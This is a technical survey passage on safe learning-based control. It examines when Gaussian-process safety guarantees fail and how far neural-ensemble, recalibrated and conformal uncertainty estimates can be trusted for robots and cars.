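Seo and colleagues most directly address the problem of a filter in an unfamiliar state, where they warn it may act randomly or even make the situation worse. If the fallback action itself has an uncertainty above ε, their robot halts and asks for human help. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block did not make the robot halt as long as the model still predicted reliably. Larger visual changes pushed the fallback action's uncertainty above ε, and the arm stopped.

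Halting works well for an arm bolted to a table, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride probably does too. Such systems need a fallback that doesn't depend on the learned model, such as the known backup controller that SafeMPC requires, and they must switch to it while it can still work. A car's brakes are one such fallback, but they help only while the car still has room to stop.

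## When Gaussian-process guarantees fail

The strictest safety guarantees described so far, including those of SafeOpt, SafeMPC and ActSafe, rely on the Gaussian-process (GP) bound. Under this bound, the true function lies within β standard deviations of the GP mean at every input simultaneously, with high probability. The proof is sound, but the guarantee fails if one of its assumptions is false or if an implementation uses a smaller β than the theorem requires.

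### A length-scale that is too long

The kernel's length-scale ℓ determines how far away an observation still counts as evidence. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the only observation is 0.3 away. The earlier one-observation formula, σ² = 1 − k²/1.01, then gives:

| Length-scale | Kernel value k | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (assumed) | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 (true) | 0.61 | 0.80 |

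The claimed interval is about 2.6 times too narrow. A larger β may not fix this, because under a squared-exponential kernel, a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation below about 0.7 length-scales has an infinite norm. A bump with a standard deviation of 0.3 therefore violates the theorem's assumption at ℓ = 1 for any norm bound B.

Assuming too short a length-scale is much less dangerous than assuming one that is too long. A shorter length-scale admits every function that a longer one admits, so *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) concludes that the bound still holds. B may have to grow a little, however, because the same function can have a larger norm under the shorter length-scale. The paper tests both errors on 50 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets each. When the true length-scale was 0.5 and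 the GP assumed 0.2, the intervals always contained the function. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the GP assumed 0.5, 6 of the 50 functions left their intervals more than the permitted 1% of the time. Assuming the longer length-scale also lowered the computed β from 4.45 to 4.16.

The same error caused no excess violations when the test functions were generated in a more common way. A lack of excess violations in simulation may therefore only mean that the test functions were easy.

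Held-out data can reveal a bad kernel, but only in regions the data cover. An accurate GP mean is weak evidence that the intervals are right. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) fitted several kernels to the model error of a simple simulated system. With squared-exponential kernels, the mean explained 91% of the variation, but the intervals covered only about 34% of the true values. With a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, the mean was less accurate but the intervals covered 74.5%.

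### Why data from a safe region mislead

Designers rarely know the length-scale. They usually pick the value that maximises the marginal likelihood (the probability density the GP assigns to the recorded outcomes) and then treat that value as exact. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) still describes this as typical practice.

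Suppose an agent has measured two settings 0.1 apart and got 0.5 both times. With the same prior and noise as before, a length-scale of 1 makes these data about twice as likely as a length-scale of 0.3 does, and even longer length-scales make them slightly more likely still. A factor of two is weak evidence, but maximising the likelihood discards the shorter length-scale completely. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone, Lederer and Hirche, 2021) warns that this often happens with few data, because short and long length-scales then explain the data equally well.

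More data from the same region may not help, because systems often behave smoothly while they are safe and change abruptly where they stop being safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the distance has shrunk to 0.005% of its initial value if a = 0.9999, but has grown 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. An agent that has only tried values up to 0.999 has seen only final distances near zero, so it would fit a long length-scale and extrapolate confidently past the point where the system becomes unstable.

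### Replacing β with a constant

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list implementations of SafeOpt and its variants that fix β at 2, 3 or 4. They know of no earlier implementation that used a valid bound. The SafeMPC and Lyapunov experiments described earlier also set β to 2. β is a sum that includes the norm bound B, so β = 2 can be valid only if the norm is below 2.

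One test used β = 2 and the correct kernel on 100 functions with a norm of 10. On average, the function left its interval at one or more inputs in 27% of the simulated data sets, but this rate varied greatly between functions.

A function that leaves the interval does harm only if the algorithm acts on the error, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. A violation means that SafeOpt tested a setting where the function's value was below the safety threshold.

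| Method | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Computed β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Computed β, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Computed β, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

The 4% average is little reassurance to a designer, who has only one function and can't know in advance whether it is the one with 28.6%. The designer also can't tune β by trial and error, because the trials would have to be safe too. The computed β comes from a formula that uses the recorded inputs instead of a worst-case information gain, which makes it small enough to use. In the 2021 experiments, a similar formula gave values between about 4 and 5.

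### A norm that data can only bound from below

Data can show that the norm bound B is too small, but never that it is large enough. Many functions pass through the same measurements, and the smoothest of them has the smallest norm. The true function may vary sharply between measurements, so its norm can be much larger. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) note in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that finite data generally give only an underestimate of the norm.

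Choosing a very large B to be safe has drawbacks, as the table shows. It also increases the computation that sampling-based methods need. The number of sampled models that Vignola and colleagues need for their guarantee grows roughly in proportion to exp(d_x B²/2), where d_x is the number of state dimensions. With four dimensions, raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies the number by about nine million.

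A generous B widens the interval less when the bound is tighter. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) computes the tightest interval consistent with B and a strict limit on the noise. In one test, doubling B widened this interval by only 20%, while the standard GP interval, already about 50 times wider, doubled. But doubling the noise limit widened the tight interval by 79%. A designer who uses it can therefore choose a generous B but needs a reliable noise limit. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) extends such bounds to more complex descriptions of noise.

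### Noise with outliers or a bias

The standard theorem requires noise that is Gaussian or has similarly thin tails. Repeated measurements at one setting can check the typical spread of the noise but may miss rare outliers. Suppose the true value is 0, the GP assumes a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a sensor glitch returns 1. At that input, the GP mean becomes 0.99 and σ becomes 0.10. With β = 6.5, the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.64 and excludes the true value.

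The noise must also have zero mean at every step, regardless of what happened before. A draining battery breaks this condition by pushing every measurement in the same direction. Collecting more data then shrinks σ but doesn't remove the bias.

Recent work relaxes the assumption that noise is Gaussian. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives new bounds and tests one in a safe-control task, where an older standard bound had the lowest success rate. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also covers several kinds of noise, but its guarantee still depends on the norm. With either approach, the designer has to describe the noise correctly.

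### Safety from a slope limit alone

LoSBO, the last method in the table, is the 2024 paper's alternative to relying on the GP for safety. After measuring a value y at setting x, it certifies another setting x′ if

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible noise, L is the steepest possible slope and h is the safety threshold. If E and L are valid and the starting settings are safe, every test is certain to be safe, not just likely to be. The GP only chooses which certified setting to test next, so a wrong kernel can slow learning but can't cause a violation.

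LoSBO also found better settings than SafeOpt with the correct B, though there is no proof that it explores enough. The comparison favored LoSBO in one respect, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function's steepest slope and added 10%, which is impossible for an unknown system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests obtaining L from physical knowledge or detailed simulation. That is more realistic than guessing a norm, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cautions that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial in practice.

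Measurements can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough. In the earlier braking example, L = 1 was valid. With L = 0.5, the first test at 1 m/s would have certified speeds up to 2.6 m/s, even though the car hits the barrier above 2.45 m/s. If the outcome jumps, as when a foot strikes the ground, no finite L is valid.

The grid in the Lyapunov method depends on similar constants. In the earlier example, a state passed the test with a margin of 0.03 to cover the gaps between grid points. If the dynamics changed three times as fast as assumed, the margin would have to be 0.07 and the state would fail. SafeOpt avoids this danger because it tests only grid points, but a coarse grid can stop it from exploring. When Tokmak and colleagues used it to tune six and eight parameters, it hardly explored.

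### Estimating the norm

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates the norm bound B with a neural network trained on artificial functions whose norms are known. The 2025 method of Tokmak and colleagues adds a safety proof. It generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the data so far and sets B to roughly the 920th-smallest of their norms or higher. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too low for two. The method improved the controller of a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials without a safety violation. With the paper's settings, the proven probability of staying safe is about 89%, which is low for expensive hardware.

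The proof assumes that the true function's norm is drawn from the same distribution as the norms of the randomly generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the distribution the true function comes from, so this assumption is a prior belief about that function. The generated functions use the same kernel, so a wrong length-scale affects them too.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. It samples functions consistent with the data and takes the highest and lowest sampled values at each setting as the ends of the interval. The samples can include jumps, which standard GPs represent poorly. For a single safety function on a grid of 100 settings, the basic theorem requires about 2,300 samples for the intervals to contain the true function with 90% probability, at 99%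 confidence. This method also tuned a real pendulum without a violation. But it assumes that the whole true function, not only its norm, comes from the distribution that generates the samples.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm without assuming that the function is random. They measure the function on finer and finer grids, calculate the smallest norm consistent with the measurements each time, and extrapolate to the value at which it levels off. On simple functions with known norms, their upper estimate was too low only once, by less than 0.01%. But the measurements must be noise-free and cover the whole domain densely, and the function must be smoother than the kernel requires. The method doesn't yet cover the squared-exponential kernel. It suits their application, approximating a known but slow controller, but an agent that must not visit unsafe states can't collect measurements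 across the whole domain.

### Allowing for a wrong kernel

Capone and colleagues use a range of length-scales instead of a single value. They start from a prior distribution over length-scales, update it with the data, and choose a range that contains the true one with high probability. After the two measurements of 0.5, for example, a length-scale of 0.3 could stay in the range because the data provide little evidence against it.

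Their interval uses the σ of the shortest length-scale in the range and widens it to cover the others. For a range from 0.3 to 1, the general formula raises the earlier 0.80 to about 1.5, above the prior standard deviation of 1. A smaller widening factor is sometimes enough, for instance with the squared-exponential kernel. The new assumption is that the true function is drawn at random from a GP whose length-scale is itself drawn from the designer's prior.

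The bound in the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues needs no such prior, but it does assume that the true and assumed kernels differ by at most a known amount at every pair of inputs. In the test with the overly long length-scale, its intervals contained every function in every run but were about 95 wide on average. They are useless in practice, because a function with a norm of 2, like the one plotted in the paper, always stays between −2 and 2.

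A third approach, by Bogunovic and Krause, splits the true function into a part that fits the kernel and a remainder of at most ρ. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) describes how the confidence interval widens to cover both the remainder at the input and its effect on the data. Someone still has to certify ρ, and if an unseen sharp drop lies just outside the safe region, ρ may have to be as large as the drop.

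### What a safety theorem supports

A GP safety theorem for learned dynamics supports a conditional statement. **If**

- the prior model's error, f* − μ_0, fits the chosen kernel and hyperparameters, with a norm of at most B,
- the noise is independent, averages zero, and has tails no heavier than assumed,
- every smoothness constant and grid margin that the algorithm uses is large enough,
- the agent starts with a policy that is safe under every model its prior knowledge allows, and
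- the program uses the theorem's β and checks the cost under every plausible model, or under as many sampled models as the proof requires,

**then**, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π_n that the agent runs satisfies J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d.

The δ in this statement accounts for unlucky noise and any random sampling, but not for the chance that a condition is false. Suppose a designer sets δ = 0.01 and estimates a 10% chance that some condition fails. The probability of a violation could then be as high as 10.9%, and lowering δ to 0.001 would reduce that upper limit only to 10.1%.

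## How far neural uncertainty estimates can be trusted

No theorem comparable to the Gaussian-process bound links disagreement within a neural network ensemble to its error, so researchers have to measure whether disagreement is a reliable guide to error.

Safety requires an error bound that holds at every state and action the optimiser may choose. Wendl and colleagues define a calibrated model as one whose error bounds hold together, with probability 1 − δ, across all states, actions and episodes. Tests on held-out data usually check a weaker condition, that the model's intervals contain the right share of outcomes on average. A model can pass such a test with 95% coverage even if all its misses occur in one small region of states and actions.

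Coverage also falls as a plan gets longer. If misses are independent across steps, all 50 steps of a plan fall within their 95% intervals with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%.

| Coverage per step | Width of the interval, if errors are Gaussian | Coverage of all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | ±2.0 standard deviations | 8% |
| 99% | ±2.6 | 61% |
| 99.9% | ±3.3 | 95% |

Real misses, where the true state falls outside the predicted range, tend to cluster. With 95% coverage per step, the coverage of a whole 50-step plan could be anywhere between 0 and 95%, depending on how the misses are related. With 99.9% coverage per step, it is at least 95% however they are related, because the chance of any miss is at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%. A safe planner therefore depends on estimating the rarest errors, for which it has the least data.

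### Right order, wrong size

Disagreement among networks can rank prediction errors well and still be far too small as an estimate of their size. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a released world model of a four-legged robot that uses the disagreement among five networks as a penalty on reward. The test data were ten recorded 20-second walks. Over predictions of 100 steps, or two seconds, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error.

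If disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of errors would be smaller than it. The measured share was 16% for single steps and 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying disagreement by 6.6 for single steps, by 31 over 100 steps and by 42 over 368 steps. The weight of an uncertainty penalty can correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows with rollout length. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

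Some of the growth comes from how the released code runs its rollouts. After every step, the code averages the five networks' predictions and feeds that average back to all of them, so their differences never accumulate. When Singh instead fed each network its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33%.

The networks also have too much in common, since they share a large core and 89% of their parameters. If the error of network i is b + e_i, where b is the part common to all the networks, their disagreement measures only the spread of the e_i. For example, if every network underestimates a stopping distance by about 0.5 m and their individual errors vary by 5 cm, the disagreement is 5 cm. Adding more networks of the same kind leaves b unchanged.

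Separate networks only reduce the problem, because they still share their training data and usually their architecture. Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on walks left out of training, with each network predicting from its own earlier predictions. Coverage over 100 steps was 42% for five networks with a shared core and 48% for three fully separate ones.

Singh traced another fault to the training objective. Each network also predicts a noise level σ, and the code trains it by drawing a sample from the predicted distribution and squaring the sample's error. On average this gives

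(μ − y)² + σ²,

where y is the real outcome. The loss is lowest at σ = 0 however noisy the environment is, so the predicted noise collapses. In a test with known noise, this objective gave a σ 22 times too small, while the standard likelihood objective got the average level almost exactly right. The robot's penalty does not use σ, so the fault did no harm there. But a method that separates noise from ignorance, such as Infoprop, would be working with a noise estimate close to zero.

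### When the environment changes

Researchers have long tested uncertainty estimates on data unlike the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) reports a large comparison of this kind for classifiers. Standard benchmarks for such tests change the inputs, for instance by corrupting images. According to Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, ensembles do comparatively well on these benchmarks, but their estimates get worse as the changes get larger.

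A floor that turns slippery is a different problem, because the same state and action now lead to a different outcome. After training, σ(s, a) depends only on the state and action, so if the true dynamics change from f*, the prediction error at (s, a) may become very large while σ(s, a) stays the same.

A model that receives several past observations could in principle detect the change from how objects have been moving. Khan and Šiljak tested this with DINO-WM, the latent world model from the earlier two-room example. In this test, the images show a simulated pusher moving a T-shaped block, and the model predicts features of the next image, not the image itself. They trained three predictors, changed the physics partway through each of 200 runs, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the change. The predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step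 ahead.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Gap between predicted and observed image features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 0.77 | × 2.08 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.07 | × 1.30 |
| Sudden shove, at the step it happens | × 11.2 | × 1.00 | × 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error nearly tripled while disagreement fell. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The largest rise in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in lighting that did not affect the physics.

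The images contained evidence of the slippery floor, since a small classifier could partly recognise it from the same three frames. But the predictors made almost no use of the block's motion. When Khan and Šiljak removed all motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the one-step prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. All the training data had the same friction, so the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next image, and using motion would have improved the predictions very little during training.

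The car has the same problem if its model omits tyre temperature, because all the networks then lack that variable. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more diverse ensemble would not help. They suggest inferring the dynamics from recent experience instead, as one walking robot does by estimating friction, payload and terrain from about half a second of data.

They trained their three predictors for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, and tested only one task. But the released model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain that result.

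### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

In a latent world model, an error can also become undetectable as a rollout continues. Berger and colleagues studied the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the type that LAMBDA uses, on four simulated tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and measured uncertainty with five separate one-step predictors.

When predictions started from an unfamiliar state, an ensemble that predicts measured positions and speeds became unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high. The RSSM's rollouts instead drifted towards familiar internal states. Disagreement fell as they drifted, even though the predicted motion remained far from the real motion. Where the familiar states were also rewarding, the model overestimated the return.

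A constrained agent could miss a crash this way. Suppose the car starts to skid in a way the model has never seen, but the rollout returns to normal driving within a few simulated steps. The predicted cost and the uncertainty penalty are then both low for the rest of the rollout. Berger and colleagues found disagreement informative about single steps, so ending the rollout at the first uncertain step should work better than adding up uncertainty over a long rollout.

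The drift does not always occur. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, disagreement kept rising over 50 simulated steps, but it became less useful because its rank correlation with the physical error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth.

### How optimisation finds the missed errors

An uncertainty penalty prevents model exploitation only where the ensemble detects the model's errors. Suppose 1,000 dangerous plans look rewarding because of model errors, and the ensemble flags 95% of them. The optimiser will still choose one of the remaining 50 if that plan has the highest predicted reward. Because the optimiser searches for high predicted reward rather than picking dangerous plans at random, the 95% detection rate can overstate how much protection the penalty gives.

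Optimisation and exploration also move the agent towards the edge of its data, where disagreement is less reliable. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared the disagreement among five predictors with their later errors. The rank correlation was 0.68 on data from a policy that performed the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, on data from random actions.

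Vakalis combined disagreement with a measure of how close an input is to the training data, fixed the resulting score in advance, and tested it on new kinds of data. In both tests, this score ranked errors less well than disagreement alone, which remained informative.

### Where disagreement does track error

The evidence is more favourable for models that predict measured positions and speeds in a fixed environment. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues map a model's error and ensemble disagreement over the same states and actions. Both are low near the training data and high away from it, so a threshold on disagreement identifies a region where the model is accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues rely on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that the networks have enough capacity. Infoprop is based on the further assumption that the networks are unbiased, which means that the shared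 error b is zero within this region.

Eisele and colleagues checked Dyna-SAuR more strictly. They compared the model with the simulator at every point of two 81 × 81 grids of states, with 32 random actions at each point. No tested error inside the certain region reached 0.01. Searching for the worst case is much closer to what safety requires than taking an average. However, the check covers only single steps and two slices of a four-dimensional system.

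Wendl and colleagues report that ensemble disagreement gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Their algorithm, SOOPER, depends on these estimates at every step. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, assuming that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows a cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over immediately. For example, if the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10 and the pessimistic estimate is 12, the total is 22 and the learned policy may continue. If the remaining cost is really 18, the episode will end over budget, at 28.

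SOOPER kept its average cost within budget throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, and in five repetitions on a real race car. It stayed within budget in simulation even when random noise shifted every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, a kind of noise its theory does not cover.

These results are strong evidence for the complete method, but they don't measure how well the ensemble is calibrated. Wendl and colleagues say the method is robust to noise partly because its cautious policy is sufficiently conservative. Such a policy can compensate for uncertainty estimates that are too low.

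Differences in test conditions probably explain much of the conflict between these findings and the failures above. The maps and the grid check used separately trained networks, measured states, unchanged dynamics and single-step predictions, whereas the failures appeared with shared networks, camera images, altered physics or long rollouts.

### Recalibration

Recalibration on held-out data can correct a model's intervals when they have the wrong width. Suppose the model's 95% intervals contain only 83% of held-out outcomes, while its 99% intervals contain 95%. Recalibration then gives the planner the model's 99% interval in place of its 95% interval.

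In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) added recalibration to existing algorithms and found that it consistently improved planning and exploration and reduced the amount of data needed. On the simulated HalfCheetah robot, their system matched or beat the leading method of the time with half as many samples. These performance gains don't establish that recalibration prevents constraint violations.

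Wendl and colleagues mention recalibration as a way to obtain a calibrated model, but it provides calibration only on average, and that average depends on the policy. Suppose the recalibrated intervals cover 97% of outcomes on the dry floor and 77% on dust. If 90% of the held-out data come from the dry floor, overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. Under a new policy that spends half its time on dust, coverage is only 87%, although neither the model nor the floor has changed. If optimisation shifts the policy towards the dusty route because the model underestimates that route's cost, coverage falls towards 77%.

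Singh tried a separate correction factor for each prediction length. With factors fitted on nine walks and tested on the tenth, the share of errors within one standard deviation came within ten percentage points of the 68% target. But only 84% of errors over 100 steps were within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. This is a serious weakness for a planner that needs 99.9% coverage. On walks that the model had never seen, the factors met the target in only 72 of 180 checks, though coverage pooled over all the walks was close to the target at 100 steps.

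### What a conformal threshold leaves open

Conformal prediction does not require a Gaussian distribution, but a threshold fitted to familiar data limits false alarms, not missed hazards. For example, if the permitted false-alarm rate is 10%, a broken detector that returns a random number between 0 and 1 will get a threshold of about 0.9. It will meet the false-alarm guarantee but miss about 90% of hazards.

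At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Khan and Šiljak's disagreement alarm detected 2% of the runs on the slippery floor, fewer than the 5% that a random score would detect.

Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even when their threshold-based detector classifies it as familiar. They also warn that their ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

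To limit missed hazards, a designer needs examples of hazards. A designer with 19 recorded hazards could set the alarm threshold at the lowest score among them. A new hazard of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of scoring lower and going undetected. This threshold may cause many false alarms, and the 5% limit does not apply to kinds of hazard that nobody has recorded.

Conformal prediction can also cover a whole planned trajectory, which avoids the fall in coverage from 95% to 8%. For each of 99 calibration drives, the method divides the prediction error at every step by the disagreement at that step and keeps the largest ratio. If the 95th smallest of these 99 ratios is 4, a margin of four times the disagreement covers every step of a new drive with 95% probability. This 95% guarantee requires at least 19 calibration drives. Guaranteeing 99.9% coverage at each step separately would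 require at least 999 independent calibration examples.

Seo and colleagues use a high percentile of each trajectory's uncertainty instead of the maximum, which makes their threshold less sensitive to noise. With the 95th percentile, two steps out of 50 may exceed the threshold without counting as a failure of the guarantee, even though a single step can be enough to cause a crash.

**Changing policies.** The trajectory version still requires the new drives to be exchangeable with the calibration drives. A policy update breaks this condition, especially if the optimiser used the calibrated margins to choose the new policy. The designer can collect new calibration drives after each update, but only by running the new policy. A safety filter or fallback policy can reduce the risk of these drives, but it must stay in place afterwards because the calibration applies to the combined system.

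**Adaptive margins.** Adaptive conformal inference avoids separate calibration drives by updating the margin m after every step:

m ← m + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted share of misses, and η sets the size of the updates. Adding up the updates over N steps gives

share of misses = α + (m_end − m_start)/(ηN).

As long as the margin stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero regardless of the policy or environment. But the margin can widen too slowly, as when the car in the earlier example suddenly reaches ice. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1 m, a miss widens the margin by 9.5 cm and a success narrows it by 0.5 cm. If the margin is 10 cm when the errors jump to 75 cm, there will be seven misses before it is wide enough.

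This method and the measure in the last column of the table above both use errors that the agent has already observed. Khan and Šiljak favour such measurements because they responded to the changed physics, while disagreement did not. The car can slow down in response to an observed error, but a planner can't use such errors to anticipate a surface that the car has not yet touched.

### Measurements that would justify trust

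A designer relying on an ensemble for safety should measure **multi-step coverage under the new policy**. This means running the optimiser's chosen policy, with a fallback in place, and counting the drives in which every real state stayed within the predicted margins. The drives should be independent, and each counts once however many steps it has. If 59 drives pass without a miss, the designer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such drives stay within the margins. Showing this for at least 99% of drives, with the same confidence, takes 299 drives without a miss. Singh's data set of ten walks is far too small for this test, which must be repeated after any substantial change to the policy.

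Measuring the **missed-hazard rate** requires known dangerous situations that the model has not trained on. These should include unfamiliar images and changed dynamics, such as a slippery floor that looks normal. An alarm should count as a detection only if it comes early enough to act on. For example, if a car needs 1.5 m to stop, an alarm 1 m from the barrier is a miss.

The **error in the highest-cost cases** can be large even when the average error is small. Suppose a model correctly predicts zero cost for 95 drives out of 100, and predicts a cost of 4 for the other five, which really cost 20 each. The average error is 0.8 per drive, but the error in each of the five costly drives is 16. With a budget of 0.5 per drive, the policy appears to meet the limit because its predicted average cost is 0.2, but its real average cost is 1. The designer should choose the cases for measuring this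 error by their real cost, because choosing them by predicted cost would leave out hazards that the model missed completely.

The error should also be measured in the quantity that determines the cost. Vakalis tested three latent models of a running robot. The changes they predicted in image features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real changes, but their predictions of how an action would change the robot's speed were worse than predicting no change. If the cost depended on speed, as it did in CAP's HalfCheetah task, a test on image features would have missed these errors.
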